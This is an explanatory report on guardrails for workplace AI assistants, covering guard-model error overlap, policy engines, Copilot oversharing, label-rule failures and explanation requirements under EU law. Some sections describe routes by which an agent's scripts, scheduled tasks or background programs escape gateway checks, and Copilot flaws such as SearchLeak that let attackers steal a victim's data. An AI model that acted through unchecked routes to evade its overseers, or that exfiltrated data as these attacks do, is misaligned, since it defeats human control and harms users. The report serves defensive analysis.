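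Combining a model with a different kind of check worked better. A set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns missed 13.4% on its own, but the rules and one of those models together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Yang also extended the rules to catch more cases, but the extra rules added nothing to a group of three models, which had already caught those cases.

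Yang wrote the rules and had already adjusted them using some of the test material. On new material about cloud services, the rules missed 53%. On another team's collection of risky commands, the rules and the models shared more of their mistakes. No one in these tests tried to evade the checks, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The results are good evidence against relying on several similar models, but weaker evidence that rules and models fail independently.

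In Jing and colleagues' results, models also tended to make the same errors on permission decisions. Safeguard approved 12 forbidden requests, and Qwen3.5-9B approved 11 of the same requests, compared with about seven expected by chance. False denials overlapped too. Safeguard failed to approve eight of the ten lawful requests that Qwen3.5-27B refused, compared with about two expected by chance. Overlapping false denials do less damage, because when two guards refuse the same lawful request, only one request is blocked. But Safeguard refused so many other lawful requests that the overlap barely helped.

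A layer poorly suited to the actions it checks can block much more than 2% of legitimate work. In tests of *Parallax* (2026), a safety design for AI agents, a configuration that ran a classifier on every type of action blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of these errors because it was trained to find prompt injections in text but was applied to file operations and emails. The default configuration skipped the classifier for the actions it tended to misclassify and blocked none of the 50.

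Reviewers don't have to be unanimous. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) studies a similar problem, deciding whether a model has passed enough tests for release, and finds that requiring every test to pass rejects more good models as the number of tests grows. If two of three independent reviewers were instead enough to approve or block a request, the checks above would miss 2.8% of forbidden requests and block 0.12% of lawful ones. A company might accept this for searches and drafts but still require unanimity for payments.

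### Actions that never reach a reviewer

This arithmetic applies only to actions that a reviewer sees. If 5% of harmful actions bypass every check, the system will miss at least 5% of them, however many reviewers it has.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent can act and eight ways to arrange the checks. A gateway like Uppala's can check only the tool calls that pass through it, such as when Brenda's assistant saves her goals with an approved tool. If the assistant can also run scripts, a script could write a file directly or schedule a task for midnight, and neither action would reach the gateway.

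An agent can act through five routes that no arrangement of checks outside the operating system's kernel covers. The kernel is the core software that handles access to files and the network. The routes include direct file operations, scheduled tasks and programs that keep running in the background. Combining a gateway with the agent's own permission checks doesn't close these gaps, because it only adds information about calls that one of them could already check.

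A check in the kernel could in principle cover at least 13 of the 15 routes, but it might detect only that a program opened a certain file, not which tool or request was responsible. That would make it hard to apply a rule about Brenda's role. The kernel-level product that Toyoda and colleagues tested covered much less than the design allows. It checked seven of 15 test actions, and the eight it missed included every tool call.

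The tests used only four of the 15 routes, so the results for the others rest on analysis of the designs. A route counts as "checked" if a guard had the chance to decide, whether or not it decided correctly. The list still helps a company decide what an assistant should be able to do. An HR assistant doesn't need to run scripts or open its own network connections, so the company can remove those abilities instead of monitoring them. Removing them is harder for a coding assistant, which needs them for its work.

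### When an engine can decide and when a model has to interpret

A policy engine can judge authorisation whenever the answer follows from a written rule and machine-readable facts. This covers more cases than it may seem. To check their labels, Jing and colleagues rewrote the evidence in their 50 scenarios as separate facts, such as the limit of a delegation and whether it was still active, and wrote a formal rule for each scenario. Two separately written programs reproduced the experts' labels in 198 of the 200 contexts. The other two depended on whether the approver had the authority to approve, and the text didn't include that information.

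The researchers could see the scenarios when they wrote these rules, whereas a company would have to write its rules before the requests arrived. But the result suggests that turning text into facts is often harder than deciding what follows from them. An engine can handle Leah's refunds if the company records her delegation in a form with an amount and an expiry date, but if the delegation exists only in an email, a person or a model has to read it first.

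*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a check that ignores ordinary prose in users' requests. Most of the check's false alarms came from requests that named the recipient only in prose, when the recipient wasn't on the approved list. A model could reasonably read those requests. Seven other false alarms came from ambiguous rules, such as one that allowed posting on a website but didn't make clear whether this covered a particular page. A better model can't resolve this ambiguity, because the person who wrote the rule never decided what it covered.

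Some access decisions have no set rule. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked people whether phone apps should have access to data such as their location and contacts. Models agreed with the majority on up to 86% of the tasks, but with some individuals only 27% of the time. When a model had read a person's stated preferences and disagreed with their decision, the person preferred the model's choice on reflection in 49% of cases. A model may be helpful here because users' first answers weren't a reliable standard. However, the researchers assumed that apps wouldn't try to manipulate the model, and a company's restricted files need a firmer rule than personal preference.

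When a model has to interpret a rule, examples help. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, added examples and counterexamples to 28 written rules. All 23 models tested then caught more violations, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 21 raised fewer false alarms. One model wrongly interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions before the change and 4.8% after it. Beno works for a company that sells such checks and used synthetic data, but adding examples is easy enough that a company could try it on its own rules.

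A model can also draft the rules and leave the decisions to an engine. *Reparo* (2026) tests this by having models write access policies from the files of software projects. The policies produced the expected decision in 98.2–99.6% of cases for OpenFGA, 82.0–86.5% for Cedar and 76.3–80.2% for Rego, another policy language. The drafts were less accurate where decisions depended on more conditions, so an administrator should check each draft before it takes effect.

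A better test of the two views would use a company's real requests to compare three systems: an engine working from recorded facts, a model reading the original text, and a model that extracts the facts for an engine to judge. It would count incorrect approvals, false denials and failed reviews separately, and let attackers write some of the evidence. Jing and colleagues' results already favour the engine wherever it can compute the answer. For the remaining cases, having the model extract facts for the engine seems more promising than letting the model decide, particularly if a person confirms any new permission. For example, the owner of the restructuring plan might write in an email that Brenda may read the page about new desks. A model could find the email and prepare a change to the access list. Once the owner confirms the change, the engine can apply the permission to every later request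 without calling the model.

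## Whether existing permissions are enough: evidence from deployed assistants

A policy engine can apply every recorded permission correctly and still show an employee a restructuring plan she shouldn't see, because the recorded permissions may be broader than anyone intended. People who sell, run and attack these assistants disagree about whether a company can rely on its existing permissions.

Microsoft tells SharePoint administrators that Copilot shows users only data they already have permission to view, and that companies should get those permissions right before switching it on. In its deployment guide, Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks companies face with Copilot. It attributes the problem to overly broad permissions and internal controls that companies don't enforce.

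### Permissions that relied on effort

Michael Bargury, whom John interviewed for the Fortune article about Brenda, thinks this underestimates what has changed. He argues that companies built their permission systems for humans and assumed that enough friction would deter curious people. Looking through thousands of files is tedious, so most people never found the ones left open, but an AI agent doesn't get tired or frustrated.

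Bargury is co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, a startup that raised $125 million in August 2026 to police AI agents inside companies, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He says he has seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access to it, but the article gives no numbers or company names. The article's layoff scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence of a leak either.

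Still, the argument is plausible. Suppose Brenda can open 100,000 files. Looking through them at one minute each would take almost 1,700 hours, which is most of a working year. Office software had a search box long before Copilot, but she would have needed a reason to type "restructuring" into it. Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a handbook from a company that sells permission-management software, points out that users once had to know what to search for, whereas Copilot can bring up an overshared file in reply to an ordinary work request. This seems a bigger change than speed, because employees can now come across secrets they weren't looking for.

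Antena 3's *„90% din ce fac a fost deja înlocuit”*, a Romanian news report, describes an interview with Charles Lamanna, who is in charge of Copilot at Microsoft. He said that a search page gives a person ten links because nobody wants to read a thousand results, while an agent can take all thousand. Lamanna was explaining how software should adapt to agents, but the difference also affects secrecy, because an agent can read a file that ranks six-hundredth and is practically hidden from a person.

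Microsoft and Bargury can both be right about the cause, since Copilot needs no new permission to reveal the plan, and an old permissions mistake now does more damage. They differ mainly on the remedy. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Bargury compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to a game of Whac-a-Mole. He recommends several layers of defence, and says companies should assume that agents will find sensitive data and focus on detecting when they do and reacting quickly.

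He adds that agents find data "they were not explicitly granted access to". This could mean files that the user can open through a forgotten group membership, or files that an agent reached by bypassing the permissions. Correcting the permissions would solve only the first problem.

### A label that Copilot ignored

A company can also set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule in Microsoft's software to stop Copilot from using the content of any item with a certain sensitivity label, even if the user is allowed to open it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content.

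That test took place after Microsoft had repaired a fault. In January and February 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders even though the emails had confidential labels and a DLP rule should have excluded them. Microsoft attributed this to a code error, which it tracked as CW1226324. Other folders don't appear to have been affected.

Microsoft dates the problem to 21 January. According to The Stack, it is unclear whether this is when the fault began or when users first reported it. Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February and began to deploy a fix within three hours, but by 19 February the fix had still not reached some customers. The alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing" emails and didn't mention that a DLP rule had failed, which may be why the fault attracted little attention for two weeks.

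Microsoft said that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but it conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected content. The claim about access is credible because the emails were in their authors' folders. The failure was therefore in enforcing labels, not access rights. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argues that the rules were meant to control whether the AI could process the emails, not whether the user could read them. A law firm, for example, might have promised a client that no AI would process its letters, and the firm would have broken that promise even if only the letters' author saw the summary.

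The claim that the policies were intact is true only in that the rules were still in place. Copilot didn't apply them, much as the system in Zhou and colleagues' experiment kept recording rejections without enforcing them. An administrator who checked only the settings would have found nothing wrong, but asking Copilot about a labelled test email in each folder would have exposed the fault.

It is hard to tell how much harm the fault did. Knutsson reports for Fox News that Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations it affected, and TechInformed found no figure for the number of emails. Microsoft didn't answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had spread within or beyond the affected organisations. The Asana fault described earlier was more serious in kind because some customers could retrieve other companies' information, though its consequences were not necessarily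 worse.

### Attacks that use the victim's permissions

An assistant can also stay within a user's permissions but deliver the results to somebody else. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal a victim's emails, calendar entries and files if the victim clicked one link. The emails could include two-factor sign-in codes, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026). Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Varonis published its findings, so customers didn't have to install anything. WinBuzzer found no public evidence at the time that attackers had used it.

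The Next Web places SearchLeak in the same class as EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that Aim Security disclosed in 2025. EchoLeak could expose data without a click from the victim. Microsoft has fixed it too.

Microsoft's statement that Copilot shows only what the user may open could have remained true during such a theft, because the attacker could reach only what the victim had permission to read. Tighter permissions would not have fixed either flaw, but they would have limited the loss, since an attacker gains much less from an employee who can open 2,000 files than from one who can open 100,000.

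### What the vendor surveys measured

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies don't know what their assistants can access. Both sponsors sell software for managing Microsoft 365 and would benefit if readers concluded that permissions are in a bad state.

CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that 66% of 279 IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers, mostly in the United States, said their organisation had delayed or cancelled Copilot over concerns that it could expose confidential SharePoint data. The figure counts a company that waited a few weeks the same as one that gave up entirely. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Cedes the Chatbot Race and Doubles Down on Enterprise* reports that fewer than 7% of Microsoft's 450 million commercial seats have a paid Copilot licence. This is consistent with widespread hesitation, but price or lack of interest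 could explain it just as well.

News reports disagree about what another of CoreView's figures, 73%, measures. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, says that 73% of the organisations that delayed or cancelled Copilot did so because AI could reveal confidential information. Mitchell (2026), in *Two-thirds of firms delay Copilot over SharePoint risks*, says that 73% of organisations worried that AI was already revealing sensitive information internally.

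CoreView's announcement supports Mitchell. It also gives 73%, where Mitchell gives 75%, as the share of top executives who had delayed or cancelled Copilot. Palmer's version is hard to reconcile with the headline, because 73% of 66% is 48%, and CoreView says the whole 66% acted over this concern. The safest reading is that 73% were worried about leaks, which doesn't show how many leaks occurred.

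In the CoreView survey, 63% of respondents said they put off or limit reviews of who has access because the reviews take too long. Although 62% rated their security as "established" or "advanced", more than half of that group, or about a third of everyone surveyed, lacked at least one basic control.

Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports on Syskit's survey of 327 decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. The survey found that 76% had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, and that 43% had completed a thorough permission review beforehand. Poireault describes the 43% once as a share of respondents and once as a share of organisations with AI agents. If it is a share of all respondents, then as many as 57% of those that had deployed or piloted a tool, rather than 43%,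 had done a thorough review. The second reading seems more likely, because an organisation without such a tool could hardly have reviewed its permissions before deploying one.

Syskit's respondents also reported oversharing. In 41% of organisations, some SharePoint sites were open to all staff without restriction, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone". Nearly half were concerned about sites and groups that no longer had an owner, so nobody in particular would notice a bad permission. Only 22% had a formal policy on what AI agents may access, although 91% were confident that they could see which agents were active and what they could reach. While 83% said they knew exactly who could open sensitive data at any moment, only 4% could produce a complete access report within an hour. That gap is large enough to make their confidence doubtful, although slow reporting doesn't prove that they were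 wrong about access.

### Why nobody knows how often assistants leak

Syskit also found that 39% of organisations had a confirmed security incident or data exposure in the past two years caused by wrong settings or excessive permissions in Microsoft 365. Including those that only suspected one raises the figure to 90%. CoreView's *2026 State of AI in Microsoft 365* (2026), a survey of 500 IT leaders, found that 35% had dealt with incidents tied to configuration mistakes. Neither question was limited to AI, so an employee opening an overshared folder by hand would also count.

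Even a survey limited to AI assistants would not give a rate of incidents. Suppose a company has 1,000 Copilot users who each make ten requests per working day, or about five million requests in two years. The company would answer "yes" to a question about incidents whether Copilot had revealed one file by mistake in that time or 5,000, although the rate would be one in five million requests in the first case and one in 1,000 in the second.

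Lists of known incidents probably undercount leaks from overshared files. The system permitted the access, so it shows no error message, and an employee who reads about her own dismissal may not report it. The lists can also include attacks that took place only in a demonstration. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, records SearchLeak as "directly causing harm", whereas WinBuzzer describes a demonstration by researchers and a flaw that Microsoft had already repaired. The OECD cautions that the monitor's content doesn't represent its official views.

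A company could estimate its own rate by drawing a random sample of requests from its logs, looking up the files that Copilot opened for each one, and asking the owners of those files whether they had meant the employee who made the request to read them. The sample would have to be large, because even if the owners found no mistakes in 3,000 requests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000.

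### Comparing the remedies

Companies have four main remedies, each for a different part of the problem. The table shows what each would do about an overshared plan, the labelled emails in CW1226324, and a theft like the one SearchLeak made possible. The entries for theft are inferences from how the controls work, not test results.

| Remedy | Plan shared too widely | Labelled emails in Sent Items | Theft through Copilot |
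|---|---|---|---|
| Permission clean-up | Brenda can no longer open it | No effect, since authors may read their own emails | Leaves less to steal |
| Search exclusion | Copilot's search no longer finds it, but Brenda can still open it | No effect, since it covers SharePoint sites | Probably protects excluded sites |
| Label rule | Copilot doesn't use its text, if someone has labelled it | The rule that failed | May protect labelled items |
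| Monitoring | May reveal the access afterwards | May show which emails Copilot used | May raise an alarm, perhaps too late |

Cleaning up permissions is the only remedy that also stops Brenda from finding the plan without Copilot. Syskit, which sells software for this work, calls correct permissions the only way to guarantee a secure deployment and most other tools band-aids. "Guarantee" is too strong, because correct permissions would not have prevented CW1226324 or SearchLeak. Permissions also can't stop an authorised person's assistant from putting the plan in the wrong message. Preventing that requires the kind of information-flow control described earlier.

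The work is slow and never quite finished, since employees share new files every day. Microsoft therefore recommends an optional pilot, then a wider deployment and then continuing maintenance. Bargury's comparison with Whac-a-Mole is fair if a company corrects files one at a time, but it is less convincing if the company restricts access to every site shared with all staff, since one change to a site can protect thousands of files.

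Search exclusions are much quicker. Microsoft offers Restricted SharePoint Search, which temporarily limits Copilot to a list of approved sites, and Restricted Content Discovery, which hides chosen sites from Copilot and from company-wide search. A company could hide its HR site today and correct the permissions over the following months, but the HR director would also lose Copilot's help in finding her own files. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) explains that Copilot can still use a document from a hidden site if the user has it open in a program such as Word. Brenda could follow an old link to the plan, open it and ask Copilot for a summary.

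Label rules are more precise because they apply to individual files and emails. However, they depend on someone having applied the right label, and a rule that excludes everything marked "confidential" also prevents Copilot from helping people who work with confidential files all day. In its guidance on a preview version of these rules, Microsoft says that Copilot may still cite an item whose content it has excluded. If the citation includes the file's name, a name such as "Restructuring Final V3" would suggest to the user that a restructuring is planned.

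These rules are also new, and Microsoft is still extending them. A notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft Purview* puts their introduction for email between June and September 2025, only months before CW1226324. Another, in itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, says Microsoft would extend them to Office files in all storage locations, including users' own devices, from mid-April 2026. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes another rule, which stops Copilot from using email from outside the company. This should make it harder for strangers to plant instructions, but a sales team could no longer ask Copilot what a customer wrote.

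Bargury favours monitoring as the remedy, and Microsoft now sells it too. Tech Times' *Microsoft Copilot Shifts to Agent Governance* (2026) reports that Agent 365, on general sale since May 2026, gives agents their own identities and helps administrators find unauthorised ones, including some made by other companies. It costs $15 per user per month, or $180,000 a year for a company with 1,000 users.

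Detecting and reacting works best when the harm builds up over time. If an agent starts copying thousands of payroll records, an alarm after the first fifty could prevent most of them from being copied. It works badly in Brenda's case, because reading one sentence is enough to cause the harm. A monitor would also have to recognise that the file was unsuitable for her, even though its permissions would indicate that it was suitable.

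Monitoring can also produce false alarms. Microsoft says its internal agents give employees more than 65,000 responses a day, a figure nobody has independently audited. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have more than 650 false alarms to examine every day. A company that first closes its widely shared sites and hides its HR and payroll sites from search would have fewer dangerous cases for the monitor to find, and could set it to raise alarms only for the most important files.

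## What an explanation of a guardrail decision should contain

When the assistant leaves the restructuring plan out of Brenda's answer, several people may want to know why. Brenda needs to know whether she can do anything, such as ask someone for access. The administrator who receives her complaint needs the exact rule and the data it used, to correct whichever is wrong. An auditor who reviews the case six months later needs to know which rules applied when the answer was given and whether the system treated other staff the same way.

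A decision can also affect someone who never used the assistant. If a manager uses the assistant to rank staff for redundancy, those staff need to know what information about them it used and how to challenge the result.

An explanation can take three forms. The first is a decision record, in which the system stores the rule, the data and the outcome when it makes the decision. The second is a rationale, such as the assistant's earlier remark about a confidential personnel matter. The third is a set of evidence phrases, which are the words a guard model outputs as the basis for its decision, such as "role ends in February". Rationales are the easiest to read, and evidence phrases can help a developer trace a false alarm, but administrators and auditors need the decision record because the other two are not necessarily faithful.

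### A decision record for the restructuring plan

Suppose the company has a rule called HR-12, which forbids anyone outside the restructuring team to read files in the restructuring folder. The record of Brenda's request could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 January, 09:31:07 |
| Request | Read "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share", requested by the assistant on Brenda's behalf |
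| Rule and version | HR-12, version 4 |
| Attributes used | Brenda's team: payroll. The file's folder: restructuring |
| Evidence | Staff directory, read at 09:31:06. File index, last updated on 13 January at 23:00 |
| Result | Deny, no errors |
| Enforcement point | The retrieval filter removed four passages before assembling the model's input |

The version number matters because the company may have changed HR-12 by the time the auditor reads the record. The times under "Evidence" show how old the data was, which would help the administrator if someone had moved the file that morning. The last entry should come from the filter, because a record written by the policy engine alone could show a correct denial even if the filter had failed and the text had reached the model.

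With these entries, the auditor can run version 4 again on the same data and check that it gives the same result. The Janssen Project, which develops open-source identity software, describes Cedar as deterministic, so a repeated run should match the original. The auditor can also change one value at a time. If changing Brenda's team from "payroll" to "restructuring" turns the denial into a permission, her team was the reason for the denial.

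A guard model's decision needs a different record, with the model's version, the written policy, the threshold, the score and the exact text the model received. Someone could then repeat the test, although a model that writes out its reasoning may not give the same answer twice.

### What policy engines return

Policy engines differ in how much of this record they supply. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine checks each request against every rule. It denies the request if any rule forbids it or if no rule applies, and otherwise permits it. Cedar returns the decision, the rules that determined it and any errors.

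In the documentation's example, Jane asks to view a photo that belongs to Kevin and is tagged "Private". One rule lets Jane do anything with this photo, but another forbids anyone but the owner from viewing private photos. Cedar denies the request and names the second rule. The response doesn't include the tag or the owner's name, so an application that needs a full record has to store them itself.

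If neither of those rules existed, Cedar would still deny Jane's request, but its list of determining rules would be empty. Many refusals probably arise this way, because nobody has ever granted the person access. The record then shows only that nothing permitted the request, and the administrator has to find out which permission Jane was missing. A company that wants a named rule in the record has to write an explicit ban, such as HR-12.

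Errors need particular attention, because Cedar skips any rule that it can't evaluate. If Kevin's photo had no list of tags, the ban on private photos would produce an error and Cedar would skip it. Jane's personal permission would still apply, so Cedar would let her view the photo. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour because the alternative, denying every request when any rule has an error, could let one faulty new rule shut down a whole application. The response lists the error, so the application can still refuse the request, and a company should probably have it do so for restructuring files.

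AWS's *is-authorized*, which documents a command in Amazon Verified Permissions, similarly describes a result of "Allow" or "Deny" with a list of the policies responsible. OpenFGA's standard check returns only whether the user has access, and OpenFGA's *Relationship Queries* states that the check is not designed to explain why. The response has a field called "resolution", but *model_check_response.go*, part of OpenFGA's code for developers, marks it for internal use only.

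OpenFGA has a separate command for explanations, called Expand. Suppose Bob can read a planning document because he is one of its writers and all writers are readers. Expand first returns the fact that the readers include the writers. The developer then has to call it again for the writers, and may need several more calls if access passes through many groups. If the developer does this a week after the decision, the relationships may have changed, and the explanation will describe Bob's access at the time of the calls rather than at the time of the decision. A company that expects to need explanations should therefore store the relevant relationships when it makes the decision.

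### How an accurate trace can mislead

A policy engine returns its decision with a trace, which is a list of rules and errors. The trace is guaranteed to be faithful to the computation because the engine builds it from the same rule evaluations that determine the decision. A rationale, such as those Zisad's homework model wrote, is not guaranteed to be faithful in this way.

But a trace can be faithful and still lead people to the wrong conclusion. Suppose Brenda helped to plan an office move two years ago, and the company now uses the same directory group for the restructuring team. Nobody removed her, so the engine lets her read the restructuring plan. The record lists her as a member of the team, which is the attribute the engine used, but that attribute is wrong. Running the decision again won't reveal the mistake, because the second run uses the same data. Someone has to ask the head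 of the team who is on it.

The rule may also differ from what its writers meant. Perhaps they wrote "HR staff may read restructuring files" with the four people running the restructuring in mind, but the directory counts payroll clerks as HR staff. The trace would correctly show that the rule permitted Brenda's request. To catch this kind of error, the company could store each rule's purpose in a sentence, the name of the person responsible for it, and a few examples of people it should admit or refuse. An administrator could then test the rule against those examples after every change.

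A third problem is that the engine may not have received all the rules. Cedar's documentation says that supplying every policy and all the data may be too difficult or expensive, in which case the application has to choose what is relevant. If the application leaves out HR-12, the trace may show a valid permission without indicating that a ban exists. The record should therefore identify the whole set of rules the engine received, as well as the rule that decided the result.

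### When the explanation reveals the secret

"You may not open the restructuring plan" is a clear and faithful explanation, but it reveals to Brenda that a restructuring plan exists. Adding the reason, "only members of the restructuring team may read this", also reveals that a team is working on it. She could learn still more by asking about one office after another and noting which questions the assistant refuses.

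A vaguer message may not help. Suppose Brenda thinks there is a 10% chance that a plan exists, and she asks the assistant whether there is one. If a plan exists, the assistant always replies, "I can't discuss that." If there is no plan, it gives this reply only 1% of the time, by mistake. After seeing the reply, Brenda should put the chance of a plan at

0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92%

The reply reveals nothing only if the assistant is equally likely to give it whether or not the plan exists. "I found no documents on this that you can open" meets that condition if the assistant uses it in both cases, and it is true in both. "There is no restructuring plan" would also hide the plan, but it would be a lie if the plan existed, and staff who later found out would have good reason to distrust the assistant's other answers.

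Permission software already supports both approaches. WorkOS, which sells such software, advises developers to refuse explicitly when someone attempts a forbidden action, but to show only permitted items in search results. Brenda originally asked for help with her goals, so leaving the plan out of the search gives her a useful answer without making her interpret a refusal.

The drawback is that people can't complain about a mistake they don't know about. If the HR director loses access to her own plan through a directory error, she might read "I found no documents on this that you can open" and think someone had deleted it. Naming the file and the rule would let her get the error fixed in minutes.

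A reasonable compromise is to give the user a vague message and keep the full record for administrators and auditors. Each answer could include a reference number, which the HR director could send to the administrator. The number has to appear on every answer, because if it appeared only when the assistant had withheld something, users could tell that something was missing. Auditors should also check a sample of records without waiting for complaints, since few users will know they have a reason to complain.

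The log also needs protection, because it contains the plan's name, the rule and Brenda's question. An administrator who manages the holiday calendar, for example, doesn't need to see it. Most files don't need these precautions. The existence of a draft expenses policy isn't secret, so the assistant can name the file and its owner and explain how to request access. The company could mark the few files whose existence is secret and use the vague message only for those.

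### What European law requires

If Brenda works in the European Union, the law may also entitle her to an explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

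Article 15 entitles people to the personal data that a company holds about them. Where Article 22 covers a decision, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment in case C-203/22, explains what information a person must be given about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor, along with a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after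 hers so that she could check them.

The Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that a person is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". A formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it. The explanation has to show which of the person's data the system used and how. The court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the real assessment and the result it had given the customer.

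The words "actually applied" make a faithful explanation a legal requirement. A plausible rationale that a model wrote afterwards would not meet that requirement if something else had produced the decision. The table about Brenda's request would probably not meet it either, because rule numbers and timestamps mean little to most people. But a company could use such a record to write a short explanation that would meet the requirement, and to explain what would have changed the result.

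The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to protect such a secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person requesting access may see. This resembles the compromise of giving a vague message and keeping a full record, except that someone outside the company decides what stays hidden.

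Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, says the right applies when a decision involving a high-risk AI system has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including those in employment, except safety components in critical infrastructure. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, Article 86 can apply when a person makes the final decision with the system's help.

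The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It didn't amend Article 86, so that article has formally applied since August 2026. The postponed rules include the one that classifies systems as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the original proposal, says that Article 86 has no practical effect until that rule applies, because no system yet counts as high-risk. The adopted law postpones the same rule, so people probably can't rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027.

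The table shows which guardrail decisions these rights are likely to apply to. The entries are interpretations, because the judgment concerned credit scoring, not enterprise assistants.

| Decision | GDPR explanation of the logic | Article 86, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A search leaves the plan out of Brenda's answer | Probably not | Probably not |
| A guard blocks a manager's cruel email | Probably not | Probably not |
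| Software rejects a job application without human involvement | Yes | Probably |
| Software suspends an employee after repeated guard alerts | Probably | Possibly |
| A manager considers guard alerts and dismisses someone | Probably not, if the manager really decides | Possibly |

Most guardrail decisions fall into the first two rows, because being unable to open a file or send an email seldom has legal or similarly serious effects. The effects are more serious when a company uses its security log to make employment decisions, for example by suspending any employee with more than ten blocked requests. The last two entries under Article 86 depend on whether a guard used in this way counts as a high-risk employment system.

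Brenda could also use Article 15 without challenging any decision. The end date of her post is her personal data, so she could ask the company for it even though the filter rightly withholds the file. The company could object that the plan also concerns her colleagues, but under the GDPR other people's rights should not lead a company to refuse all information. In a dispute, the authority or court might decide that she may see only the sentence about herself.

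## Whether guard models' explanations are faithful

A decision record can store a guard model's input and output, but not which part of the text produced the score. That explanation has to come from the guard itself or from experiments on it.

Researchers disagree about which kind of explanation guard models should give. Some train guards to write a rationale before each verdict so that auditors can read it. Others prefer evidence phrases, because a tester can delete them and check whether the verdict changes. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) argues that reasoning doesn't make guards for harmful content more accurate, and that guards usually reach a verdict before they write out the reasoning. If so, a rationale may reveal little about how the guard decided.

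### Testing an explanation by deleting words

Suppose Brenda's manager writes, "Draft five emails that will make Brenda miserable enough to resign before February." A guard puts the probability that this is unsafe at 0.95 and names "make Brenda miserable enough to resign" as its evidence. To measure comprehensiveness, a tester deletes the cited words and runs the guard again:

comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the cited words)

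If the probability falls to 0.20, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so the verdict depended heavily on those words. To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps only the cited words:

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(cited words alone)

If the guard still gives 0.90, sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A low number is good, despite the name, because it means the cited words were almost enough to produce the verdict on their own.

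The two measures catch different faults. Suppose the manager had added "and threaten her if she stays", but the guard cited only the earlier phrase. Deleting that phrase might lower the probability only to 0.93, because the threat would remain. Comprehensiveness would be 0.02 while sufficiency stayed low, so the explanation would be correct but incomplete. If the guard instead cited only "miserable", deleting the word might lower the probability to 0.40, but the word alone might score 0.10. Comprehensiveness would be fairly good at 0.55, but sufficiency would be poor at 0.85, because the guard also relied on words it didn't cite.

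A guard could do well on both measures by citing the whole request, so a fair test has to consider how much text it cites. The test should also compare the result with deleting the same number of random words. If that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.60, then 0.35 of the 0.75 fall would probably have happened whichever words the tester removed. Deletion also leaves broken sentences, such as "Draft five emails that will before February", and the guard may be reacting to the odd wording.

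### Rationales that contradict the verdict

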